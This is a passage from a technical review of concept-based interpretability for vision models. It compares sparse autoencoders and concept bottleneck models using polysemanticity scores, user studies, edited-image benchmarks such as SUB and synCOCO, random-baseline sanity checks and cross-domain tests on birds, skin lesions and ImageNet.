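The conflict arose when Alshami and colleagues examined only the 15 images that most activate each concept, using two measures of polysemanticity. The older one, Concept Polysemantic Entropy, relies on language. A vision-language model describes the highlighted region of each image in short phrases, and the researchers merge phrases that mean the same. If $q_a$ is the share of the descriptions that use phrase $a$, and there are $A$ different phrases, the score is

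$$-\frac{1}{\log A} \sum_a q_a \log q_a,$$

which approaches 0 when one phrase dominates and reaches 1 when all are equally common. (When there are very few phrases, the method adds extra ones before the calculation.) By this measure, all five models were highly polysemantic, and CFM and the Matryoshka SAE were among the worst.

Their new measure, the Visual Polysemanticity Score, compares the highlighted regions directly. It represents each region by its DINOv2 features and sorts the 15 regions into two to six clusters. A silhouette score then measures how much closer the regions are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. If the best silhouette score exceeds a threshold, the concept counts as polysemantic. On the three datasets with part or attribute annotations, CFM and the Matryoshka SAE now had the *smallest* shares of polysemantic concepts. The results on COCO, with a threshold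 of 0.10, were similar:

| Model | Polysemantic concepts | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33% | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38% | 0.194 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 39% | 0.349 |
| DN-CBM | 62% | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65% | 0.160 |

The language-based score can rise even when the images share one concept. For example, a latent for hooked beaks might produce the phrases "beak", "bird's head" and "yellow feathers". The image-based score can err in the opposite direction, because fifteen unrelated regions may not form separate clusters, in which case their silhouette score is low and the latent counts as monosemantic. The threshold also matters, since all five models look largely monosemantic when it is strict. The ranking of the models is more informative than the percentages. CFM and the Matryoshka SAE still ranked best at low thresholds when two other vision models were used instead of DINOv2, but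 some rankings changed at higher thresholds.

### Can earlier user studies settle the conflict?

Alshami and colleagues favour the image-based score because it agrees with the user studies in the papers that introduced the SAE models. The DN-CBM user study shows how little support such studies can give. Rao and colleagues collected 22 responses from an internal survey about 15 latents and nine of CLIP's original units. They chose five latents each with good, intermediate and poor matches between direction and name. For each, participants saw the name and 12 strongly activating images from three datasets, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it.

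The latents received clearly better ratings than CLIP's units, but those with poor matches received low ratings, and Rao and colleagues conclude that some have no meaning that people can recognise. The results show that an SAE improves on CLIP's own units, but they don't establish that most of its latents are monosemantic. The study included only one SAE, so it can't be used to compare how polysemantic DN-CBM and CFM are. Seeing the name may also have influenced the ratings, because a suggested word makes a common theme easier to find.

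The argument is also partly circular. Alshami and colleagues introduced the new score because the old one conflicted with those studies, so the new score's agreement with the studies is not an independent test. Two of the benchmark's creators also helped develop CFM, one of the models that benefit most from the change.

Their own user study is better evidence. In it, 45 people judged the polysemanticity of 60 concepts from highlighted image regions. Participants agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the image-based score and 0.18 with the language-based one.

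The reported p-values are puzzling because the stronger correlation has a p-value of 0.023 and the weaker one 0.002. If both used all 60 concepts, the p-value would be far below 0.001 for the stronger correlation and about 0.18 for the weaker one. Either the two correlations use different amounts of data or the paper contains an error. Alshami and colleagues caution that the p-values don't show a significant difference between the two correlations. The results moderately support the image-based score, but that score still leaves much of the human judgement unexplained.

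Two other results for the SAE models give less evidence about meaning. Their directions overlap very little on average, but with thousands of directions, the average can be low even if there are many near-duplicates. For most of the models, accuracy collapses when a few important concepts are removed, which shows that predictions depend on those concepts whether or not anyone can understand them.

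### Are the names right?

In the study by Rao and colleagues, some latents with coherent images received poor ratings for their names, possibly because the word list contained no better names.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested names for patch latents, which are especially easy to mislabel with the name of their surroundings. CLIP-Dissect may name a licence-plate latent "car" because it relies on scores for whole images. Their alternative uses CLIP scores for individual patches. They asked 32 people about 15 latents that the two methods had named differently. Participants saw five images with heat maps and chose between the two names, a random name and "none of the above". They chose the patch-based names more often than those from CLIP-Dissect. Since the survey included only latents on which the methods disagreed, it doesn't show how often either method is right overall.

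A second test without participants gives a better idea of the error rate. Benou and Riklin Raviv treated the outlines of the 40 annotated parts in PartImageNet as perfect latents, each responding to exactly one part. Both methods had to pick each part's name from a list of 51. The patch-based method named 18 of the 40 parts correctly and CLIP-Dissect named 15. Both were wrong more than half the time, even though each concept was perfectly coherent and the right name was on the list. The patch-based method named the whole object instead of the part in eight cases, and CLIP-Dissect did so in 11.

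The same 32 people also judged the links that Benou and Riklin Raviv learn between whole-image and patch latents. For each of 20 links, participants saw the name of an object and three images with heat maps, and said whether the highlighted region was a valid part of the object. Ten of the links were learned, and ten came from a simpler method based on which latents occur together. The learned links received higher and more consistent ratings. But the researchers sampled the whole-image latents from the quarter that best matched an ImageNet class. The instructions also accepted the entire object as a valid region, so a patch latent that covered a whole car would have passed as a part of a car.

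### Do concepts help people understand a classifier?

None of these studies of SAE latents asked participants to predict what a classifier would do. The evidence on usefulness comes from studies of older kinds of concept explanation.

The most favourable result is for TCAV. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with captioned pictures, people answered almost at chance when they saw heat maps. When they saw TCAV scores instead, they almost always answered correctly, according to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022). This was an easy case for a concept explanation, since the only candidates were the object and the caption, and the scores nearly gave the answer.

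In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 online workers for a harder test with longer lists of concepts. One explanation of why a network classified a picture as a bedroom combined 37 concepts, with "bed" counting in favour and "coffee table" against. Participants who saw explanations with eight concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% with example images instead of concepts. Individual results varied widely, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the concepts offered little or no advantage.

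Longer explanations made even the first step difficult. Participants recognised 71.7% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation had eight concepts, but only 56.8% when it had 32. Most said they wanted no more than 32 concepts. A model with an NCC of 5 is well within that limit, but DN-CBM activates 615 latents on an average bird photograph, which is far too many to read through.

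Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, gave 240 people a task closer to auditing a classifier. They generated artificial images that let them control how strongly each attribute influenced the model, then asked participants which attributes the model relied on. One group received a concept-based explanation, while a comparison group saw only images and the model's predictions for them. The comparison group did better than the group given concepts. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to alter the prediction, worked about as well overall as showing only images and predictions, and they helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

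## Controlled tests with edited and synthetic images

A concept score can agree with the labels for a concept without responding to the concept itself. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues looked for the latent that best matched "sports ball" in a dictionary trained on COCO. The four pictures that activated it most all showed tennis scenes, and at least one contained no ball. Tennis pictures usually contain a ball, so a latent for tennis would agree with the ball labels fairly well. Editing the ball out of a tennis picture would distinguish a ball latent from a tennis latent, because only the ball latent should switch off.

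Photographs of birds rarely reveal whether a model's score for "blue crown" depends on the crown, because a model that recognises a blue jay can predict a blue crown from the species alone. Testing this requires an image of a blue jay with a crown of another colour, which image generators can now produce.

### Birds with one attribute replaced

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 pictures based on 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced. The pictures cover 768 combinations of species and new attribute, with 50 pictures of each.

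When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the image generator FLUX drew an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once, one from that prompt and one from a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown, which FLUX can draw much more easily. FLUX starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. Both pictures started from the same noise. At each step, the method averaged the noise predictions for the two pictures where they were similar and kept them separate where they differed. It averaged less as the pictures took shape, so they finished independently, and the researchers discarded the picture from the "any bird" prompt.

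To build SUB, researchers made 500 pictures of each combination of species and attribute, used a vision-language model to identify the attribute in each picture, and kept the 50 pictures it identified correctly with the most confidence. Volunteers then checked a sample for every attribute, and the researchers dropped the unreliable attributes. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual CUB list, people judged 98.9% of the labels correct. In CUB, when the species list marks one of these attributes as present, the label for the individual photograph agrees only 57.5% of the time.

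SUB yields two scores: how often a model detects the new attribute, and how often it correctly leaves out the old one. Alshami and colleagues tested their six supervised CBMs on it:

| Model | Detects the new attribute | Leaves out the old attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 61% |
| Concept embedding | 33% | 52% |
| Minimal | 33% | 59% |
| Autoregressive | 34% | 50% |
| Stochastic, shared matrix | 31% | 51% |
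| Stochastic, separate matrices | 34% | 52% |

Five of these models predict 95% to 96% of the concepts correctly on ordinary CUB photographs. In Bader and colleagues' tests, people picked the new attribute 94.0% of the time and avoided the old one 96.8% of the time, so the edits are easy to see.

The two columns are most informative together. The standard CBM reported the old attribute in 39% of the pictures and the new one in only 28%. All six models reported the old attribute more often than the new one, a preference that random guessing would not produce. A high score in the second column means little by itself. In Bader and colleagues' tests, a CBM with a separate network for each concept left out the old attribute every time, but it detected the new one in only 0.4% of the pictures because it hardly ever predicted that these attributes were present.

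### Memorised lists of concepts

Bader and colleagues conclude that CBMs memorise one list of concepts per species. When they gave a CBM the blue jay with a yellow crown, it predicted exactly the list for an ordinary blue jay. The models' preference for the old attribute fits this explanation, as does Saralajew and colleagues' finding that concept accuracy drops when it is measured against labels for individual photographs.

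However, species-wide labels cannot be the only cause. Bader and colleagues also trained CBMs on labels for individual photographs. With independent training, the model then left out the old attribute more often (73.6% instead of 51.6%) but detected the new one less often (32.8% instead of 40.8%). Mostly, it predicted both attributes less often. With either kind of label, the training photographs contain no blue jays with yellow crowns.

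CLIP and similar models, which were never trained on the species lists, did only somewhat better. For each body part, they had to choose one option, such as a crown colour, or "none". The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing. Depending on the model, they chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of the pictures. A CBM that takes its concept labels from CLIP may therefore make some of the same errors.

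Concept embedding models scored 45.7% in Bader and colleagues' tests and 87.2% in Alshami and colleagues' later ones, where lower scores are better. But the model in the earlier tests predicted only 81.3% of CUB's concepts correctly, compared with 96% for the later model, so the two evidently learned rather different things. High concept accuracy on CUB may go along with more memorisation, though two models are too few to establish this.

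### Before-and-after pairs for sparse autoencoders

SUB has no "before" picture of the same bird, so it can't be used to test whether a particular edit switches a latent on or off. Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs to test this.

For synCUB, they gave the image editor Flux2 a CUB photograph and a second photograph of a bird with the desired attribute. They prompted it to change only that attribute in the first photograph and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. A typical edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one. The final set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes.

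For synCOCO, Flux2 removed every instance of one kind of object from an everyday scene, such as the umbrellas from a street. Klotz and colleagues added no objects, because many additions would look absurd, like a car in a dining room. People rejected 36% of the 2,504 edits that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. The final set has 2,534 pairs and covers 79 of COCO's 80 kinds of object.

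### Matching a group of latents to an attribute

Before testing an edit, the researchers must decide which latents represent the attribute. The simplest choice is the single latent that best matches the labels. But feature splitting can spread an attribute such as "striped belly" over several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also match the attribute to groups of up to three latents.

They treat a latent as on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise. Its precision $P$ is the share of the pictures activating it that have the attribute, and its recall $R$ is the share of the pictures with the attribute that activate it. The agreement is

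$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $\beta = 1$ weights precision and recall equally, and $\beta = 0.5$ favours precision.

Suppose pictures 1 to 4 in a set of ten bird pictures show a striped belly. Latent A is on for pictures 1 and 2, latent B for pictures 1 to 6, and latent C for pictures 3 and 4. B is the best single latent by $F_1$, with 0.80, although it also responds to pictures 5 and 6, which show no stripes. The group method starts with the latent that has the highest $F_{0.5}$. It picks A, which scores 0.83, over B, which scores 0.71. It then removes pictures 1 and 2, which A covers, and adds C as the best match for pictures 3 and 4. The group counts as on if either latent is on, so it matches the labels perfectly. The search stops when the group reaches the size limit or when adding another latent no longer improves the group's $F_1$.

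Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtract its score. Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did for every kind of SAE they tested.

The method ignores the strength of each activation. A similar method that used the strengths produced groups that responded less well to the edits at nearly every dictionary size.

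### Scoring the response to an edit

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched groups change in the right direction. For each pair of pictures and each group, let $g$ be 1 if the group is on and 0 if it is off. The change is

$$\delta = g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}},$$

which is 1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average change for the added attribute minus the average change for the removed one:

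$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose 100 edits each turn a solid belly into a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, a net 55%, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.55$. The "solid" group switches off in 48 pairs and on in 8, a net 40% in the other direction, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.40$. The TAPAScore is $0.55 - (-0.40) = 0.95$.

A perfect score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. Random flips tend to cancel out, because a group unrelated to the attribute should switch on about as often as it switches off. The score also does not capture edits that weaken a latent without switching it off.

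A group could still score well if it responded to any edit. Klotz and colleagues checked for this using groups matched to attributes that the edit was not supposed to change. These groups changed in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The researchers consider both figures low, but 21% is a lot of unwanted change for the bird images. Shared latents may explain some of it, since a latent for "yellow" can belong to the groups for both a yellow crown and a yellow throat.

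### Dictionary size, birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on whole-image activations. With CLIP as the backbone, SAEs with an intermediate number of latents usually gave the best balance between matching the labels and responding to the edits.

The two measures diverged most clearly for TopK SAEs on birds. The SAEs' match with the attribute labels improved up to 2,048 latents, while their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained latents that matched the labels but didn't respond properly when the attribute changed, so selecting a dictionary by label match would have given one of the worse ones for detecting such changes. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which matched the labels best at 512 and 256 latents respectively, the two measures rose and fell together.

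On COCO, matching improved until about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off. Beyond that, the response to edits declined for BatchTopK and TopK, while for JumpReLU it declined only at 4,096. The Matryoshka SAE kept improving up to 2,048 but scored lower than the others overall.

These sizes are not a general rule. With DINOv2, the decline was milder, and on birds the Matryoshka SAE responded best at the largest sizes. CUB has only about 6,000 training pictures, so a dictionary of 4,096 has about two latents for every three pictures. For two of the SAE types, reconstruction of unseen bird pictures got worse as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. An SAE trained on millions of pictures might well support a larger dictionary.

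Matching scores were higher on COCO than on CUB. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to COCO's smaller set of concepts, which are whole objects and differ more from one another. Their CUB examples show several problems with finer concepts. The group matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange *under*parts, so it had captured the colour but not its location. For "purple underparts", which very few CUB birds have, none of the four most activating pictures showed the attribute. For "striped breast", one of the top pictures showed a striped bird that the annotators had mislabelled, which lowers the score even though the latents are not at fault.

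The backbone nevertheless encodes some of the missing concepts. The researchers trained a linear classifier on its raw activations for each labeled attribute. On birds, these classifiers matched the attributes much better than any of the SAEs did. The activations therefore contain more information about the attributes than the matched latents recover, and someone who already has labels for a concept will usually do better by training a classifier directly.

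### Do trained autoencoders beat untrained ones?

A score meant to measure learned concepts should fall when nothing has been learned. Klotz and colleagues compared their trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Agreement with the labels fell clearly in both cases, and the TAPAScore dropped almost to zero.

Three existing scores did not pass. The Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a latent's images are, hardly changed on either dataset. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which uses a trained predictor to relate latents to attributes, failed on CUB but not on COCO. CKNNA measures whether images with similar activations still have similar latents, and it was higher for the untrained SAE. This is less surprising given that random projections preserve distances well. The comparison is a little unfair to the two monosemanticity scores, because Klotz and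 colleagues averaged them over all latents, while the scores were designed for single latents.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harder test on language models. They trained SAEs with one part fixed at random values, so that the rest could adapt to it. One baseline has random directions in the decoder, and another has random weights in the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The results for BatchTopK SAEs in one layer of Gemma 2 were:

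| SAE | Variance explained | Best single latent for a concept | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column shows how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as a text's sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. The last column shows whether editing the latents can change one fact in the model's output without changing another, such as the country Paris is in but not the language spoken there. On a test of whether a description predicts when a latent activates, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90.

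Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The conclusion is convincing for the third column, where purely random directions nearly match the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by chance. The other columns support the conclusion less well because the baseline that does best on them, the soft-frozen SAE, is far from random. If $r$ is a random direction and $f$ is a perpendicular feature direction, the mixture $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal. The two baselines with truly random parts are clearly worse at editing facts.

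Their other experiment used artificial activations, so the true features were known. They made the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, which is worrying for anyone looking for signs of a rare skin disease among the latents.

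For images, Korznikov and colleagues only compared example pictures, using SAEs from four layers of a CLIP model and copies with random weights. Some trained latents in two of the layers had clearer meanings, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from the random copies was not always sharp. The controls by Klotz and colleagues are better evidence for vision models because they include scores, but an entirely untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than one with a random decoder and a trained encoder. Until somebody runs the stronger baseline on synCUB, we won't know how much of a good TAPAScore comes from learned directions.

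### How far to trust edited images

A CBM that reports a blue crown when the edited picture plainly shows a yellow one is not detecting crown colour reliably. Poor image quality probably does not explain such failures, because Bader and colleagues used only species that an ordinary classifier recognised in all 20 generated pictures. They also kept the pictures in which the new attribute was most obvious to a vision-language model. These choices make SUB easier than many real photographs, so the low scores are stronger evidence of a weakness than a high score would be of reliability.

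A correct response is weaker evidence, because the edit may have changed something else as well. In a blind recheck of synCUB, people rejected 10.7% of the pairs that the automatic check had not flagged and 20.7% of those it had. The original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so the remaining error rate may be somewhat above the 10% that Klotz and colleagues estimate. SUB's birds don't always resemble the intended species. People recognised the bird more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, but more than 90% of the time for only ten.

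Both methods also need a generator that can draw the concept and people who can check the result. Crowns and umbrellas meet these requirements. A convincing blue-white veil on a skin lesion would be much harder to draw, and a dermatologist would have to inspect every image. SUB, synCUB and synCOCO cover only birds and everyday scenes. Also, a latent's response to an edit does not show that a classifier uses the latent.

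### Robots and Sudoku boards

Synthetic images avoid the editing errors because the program that draws them specifies every concept they contain. Researchers can choose how the concepts occur together, as in Elements, the dataset of coloured shapes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) also set the rule that turns concepts into classes, so they can trace a failure to its cause.

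The first benchmark consists of two types of cartoon robots, which differ in body features such as the shape of the head, hands and feet. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A standard CBM with exactly the right concepts reached 84.5%, which rose to 92.0% after a simulated user corrected every concept.

The researchers then reproduced a problem common in real annotations. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, but the training pictures contained only six of them, and the concept list named those six instead of "pointed". This CBM reached only 85.7% accuracy after all corrections. It was right for 92% of robots with familiar feet but 77% of those with unfamiliar ones, because corrections can't supply a concept that isn't on the list. Concept embedding models and two other designs that pass on extra information did not beat the ordinary network here either.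 The embeddings contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a classifier trained on the familiar ones couldn't reliably use.

Skirzyński and colleagues found unusually direct evidence of leakage in a second experiment, where they let CLIP label the concepts and trained a label-free CBM on them. The model classified 71.9% of the robots correctly, but accuracy fell to 53.6% when they replaced every concept with its true value. To find out why, they rounded the model's original concept scores to 0 or 1. This changed none of its yes-or-no answers about the concepts, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The model's accuracy had depended on leaked information in the exact scores, which any correction erased. They saw the same drop after corrections on two real datasets.

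The results also depend on who or what makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time when correcting the well-annotated robots. But the expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, and the language model only 11%. The language model's mistakes were mostly about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

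In the second benchmark, models classify completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Each model could leave boards to a person but had to be right on 99% of the rest. A standard CBM classified 80% of the boards itself, while an ordinary network classified 3%. The ordinary network had to learn the whole rule from only 1,000 generated boards, so the gap would probably shrink with more data.

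Small concept errors add up quickly in such a task. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the resolution, each concept became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The CBM then decided 59% of the boards by itself. They expect this result to carry over to tasks with the same structure, such as checking that a form is complete, but caution that the percentages may be too optimistic for real data. A bird species is rarely defined by a strict list of conditions, so one wrong attribute need not change the answer.

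## Comparisons across birds, skin lesions and everyday objects

The tests with edited photographs cover only birds and everyday scenes. The best evidence across all three kinds of dataset comes from De Santis and colleagues, who ran M-CBM on CUB (birds), ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) and ImageNet (everyday objects). M-CBM takes candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, uses GPT-4.1 to name them and label which images show them, and trains a new concept layer on those labels.

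### One method on three datasets

De Santis and colleagues adjusted each model to an NCC of 5, so about five concepts account for 95% of a class score. In the table, "concept prediction" is how often the model ranks a random image with a concept above a random one without it, and guessing would give 50%.

| | CUB | ISIC 2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Training images | about 6,000 | about 10,000 | about 1.3 million |
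| Backbone | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Concepts | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Accuracy of the original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Accuracy of M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Concept prediction, average | 90.0% | 80.6% | 88.9% |
| Concept prediction, worst tenth | 79.1% | 67.0% | 78.4% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on birds, 4.0 on everyday objects and 6.6 on skin lesions. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for lesions, because a model that called every lesion a mole would be right on two thirds of the training images. Such a model's balanced accuracy, the average of the seven per-class accuracies, would be 14%. M-CBM's balanced accuracy is 70.1% and the original network's is 75.4%, a loss of 5.2 points, which is still the largest of the three.

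Skin concepts also seem less specific. Both the bird and lesion autoencoders started with 512 latents, but after pruning and merging, 278 concepts remained for birds and 73 for lesions. Lesion images activated 17 latents on average, and bird images activated eight. A typical skin concept is therefore active on roughly a quarter of the images, compared with about 3% for a typical bird concept.

The concept prediction scores need careful interpretation because GPT-4.1 also supplied the test labels. De Santis and colleagues say that a high score shows only that a concept is consistent and learnable. On birds, M-CBM reproduces GPT-4.1's answers very well, but those answers often differ from CUB's human labels. De Santis and colleagues did not compare GPT-4.1's answers for lesions with human labels.

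### How other concept models compare

De Santis and colleagues limited three other methods to the same NCC of 5. They used the class-agnostic version of VLG-CBM, in which the detector is run on every image for every phrase.

| Model | CUB | ISIC 2018 | ISIC 2018, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, class-agnostic | 69.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | n/a |
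| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 35.4% | 39.9% | 46.7% |

M-CBM ranks first on all three datasets. DN-CBM is the only method whose results differ sharply by domain. A likely reason is that it has to use CLIP as its backbone, while the other methods used a network already trained to classify the given dataset. When results are averaged over NCC levels from 5 to 30, which allows more concepts per decision, the better DN-CBM slightly overtakes the label-free model on ImageNet (70.0% against 69.1%). It stays behind on birds (66.2% against 71.1%) and far behind on lesions (56.1% against 67.6%).

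### What the concepts look like

For a photograph of a great grey shrike, M-CBM's most important concept was "black mask across eyes", followed by "gray body with white underparts" and "white wingbars on gray wings". A birdwatcher could check all three against the photograph.

On ImageNet, the concepts include the surroundings. In one correct prediction of "bridegroom", the concept "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" contributed the most, at 4.07 points, while "men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie" added only 1.62. This suggests that a groom photographed alone would be harder for the classifier to recognise. The label-free model's explanation for the same picture was "a wedding", "waiting at the altar" and "groom", the last of which repeats the class.

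The skin concepts read like a clinical report. One correct prediction of melanoma depended mostly on "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation", with a small contribution from "blue-white veil". The first concept combines shape, border and colour in one score, so a dermatologist who disagreed about the border could not correct that part alone. It also nearly describes melanoma itself, so the unit behind it may be little more than a melanoma detector.

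Some of the minor concepts for ordinary moles refer to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues think GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting on the example images, which marked the skin around the mole and slightly altered its appearance. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The latent could also respond to the patient's skin colour, which would be a serious problem in a diagnostic model. Changing the skin colour in the images but not the mole would help distinguish the two explanations.

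The other methods did worse on lesions. VLG-CBM's top concept for the same melanoma was "cancer". The label-free model classified the melanoma as a vascular lesion, mainly because it detected no "dryness or scaling" and no "hair follicles". De Santis and colleagues also found phrases such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" in lists that language models had written for this dataset.

### What explains the differences?

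It would be easy to conclude that concepts work well for birds and everyday objects and less well for skin. But when De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 for naming and labelling, the order of the datasets changed:

| | CUB | ISIC 2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost with GPT-4.1 (points) | 3.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy lost with InternVL3.5 (points) | 5.3 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
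| Concept prediction with GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 80.6% | 88.9% |
| Concept prediction with InternVL3.5 | 74.5% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

With InternVL3.5, ImageNet has the largest loss, and concept prediction is about equally good for birds and lesions. The class-agnostic VLG-CBM, which gets its labels from an object detector, predicted its own concepts better on lesions (73.4%) than on birds (62.0%). The ranking of the three domains therefore depends on the source of the concept labels. GPT-4.1's advantage over InternVL3.5 is smallest on lesions, where balanced accuracy differs by less than a point. Perhaps neither model labels dermatoscope images very well.

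De Santis and colleagues suggest another reason accuracy fell less on birds and lesions than on ImageNet. The bird and lesion datasets have fewer classes, so a little leaked information may be enough to make up for bad concepts.

The experiments differ in more than their domain. De Santis and colleagues trained the lesion backbone themselves because no public one was available, but downloaded the other two. The bird backbone is smaller, and the autoencoders differ in size and sparsity penalty. The ISIC 2018 test set has only about 1,500 images, so chance alone could shift accuracy on it by about a point. The reported spread between runs, about 0.1 points for lesions, leaves out most of the uncertainty because all three runs used the same GPT-4.1 labels.

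A comparison that isolated the effect of the domain would use the same backbone, autoencoder settings, number of classes and number of images per class throughout, with concept labels checked by people who know the subject. For example, researchers could take 100 images from each of the seven lesion classes, then repeatedly draw seven bird species and seven ImageNet classes with 100 images each. They would also have to match the sets for difficulty, since seven sparrow species are much harder to tell apart than seven bird species chosen at random.

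*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) already covers part of this design. It describes SAEs trained on ImageNet and tested on pencil sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs, all with ImageNet's labels. These pictures vary in style but still show the same classes, such as dogs, so the tests don't show what happens with subjects that only experts can interpret.

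### Eleven datasets with one backbone

Two papers from 2026 remove one of the confounds by each using a single CLIP backbone for many datasets. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-CBM, which gives GPT-4o a class name and a few example images, asks for concepts, and merges those whose CLIP scores rise and fall together across images. Gong and colleagues (2026) use an SAE to suggest phrases and then rebuild the activation from them. They tested this method on the same 11 datasets as PS-CBM, but with a larger CLIP model.

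Zhao and colleagues sort the datasets into three groups. The general ones are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the fine-grained ones cover aircraft, birds, flowers and food. The "domain-specific" group contains textures, skin lesions, satellite images and human actions, so only part of it requires expert knowledge. Averaging the published accuracies within each group gives these differences, in percentage points, from a linear classifier on the raw activations:

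| Model | General | Fine-grained | Domain-specific | Skin lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | −2.4 | −5.8 | −3.7 | −9.6 |
| DN-CBM | −0.3 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| VLG-CBM | −2.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| PS-CBM | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Gong and colleagues | +0.1 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The hardest kind of dataset differs between methods. Label-free CBMs lose the most accuracy on fine-grained images, VLG-CBM on general ones (because of ImageNet), and the method of Gong and colleagues on lesions and satellite images. Gong and colleagues suggest that general vision-language models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours precisely. Their method finds concepts in the activations, but its accuracy on lesions was 81.4%, the same as that of LaBo, an earlier model whose concepts come from a language model that never saw the images.

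Neither paper gives balanced accuracy for lesions. About 67% of the lesions in the collection are moles, so a model could score about 67% by labelling every lesion a mole. The label-free model scored 70.2%, and LM4CV, another model in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, scored 66.8%. These two models may have learned little more than that most lesions are moles.

DN-CBM looks far better here than in the tests by De Santis and colleagues. With the CLIP ResNet-50 backbone, it classified 66.6% of the birds correctly with all 8,192 concepts available and 38.2% at an NCC of 5. The number of concepts allowed per decision thus matters more than the choice of dataset.

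Zhao and colleagues try to account for this with a score that lowers a model's accuracy if it has many concepts. In principle, $k = \lceil \log_2 l \rceil$ yes-or-no concepts are enough to tell $l$ classes apart, so for a model with $m$ concepts they compute

$$\text{CEA} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{(\log_k m)^{0.25}}.$$

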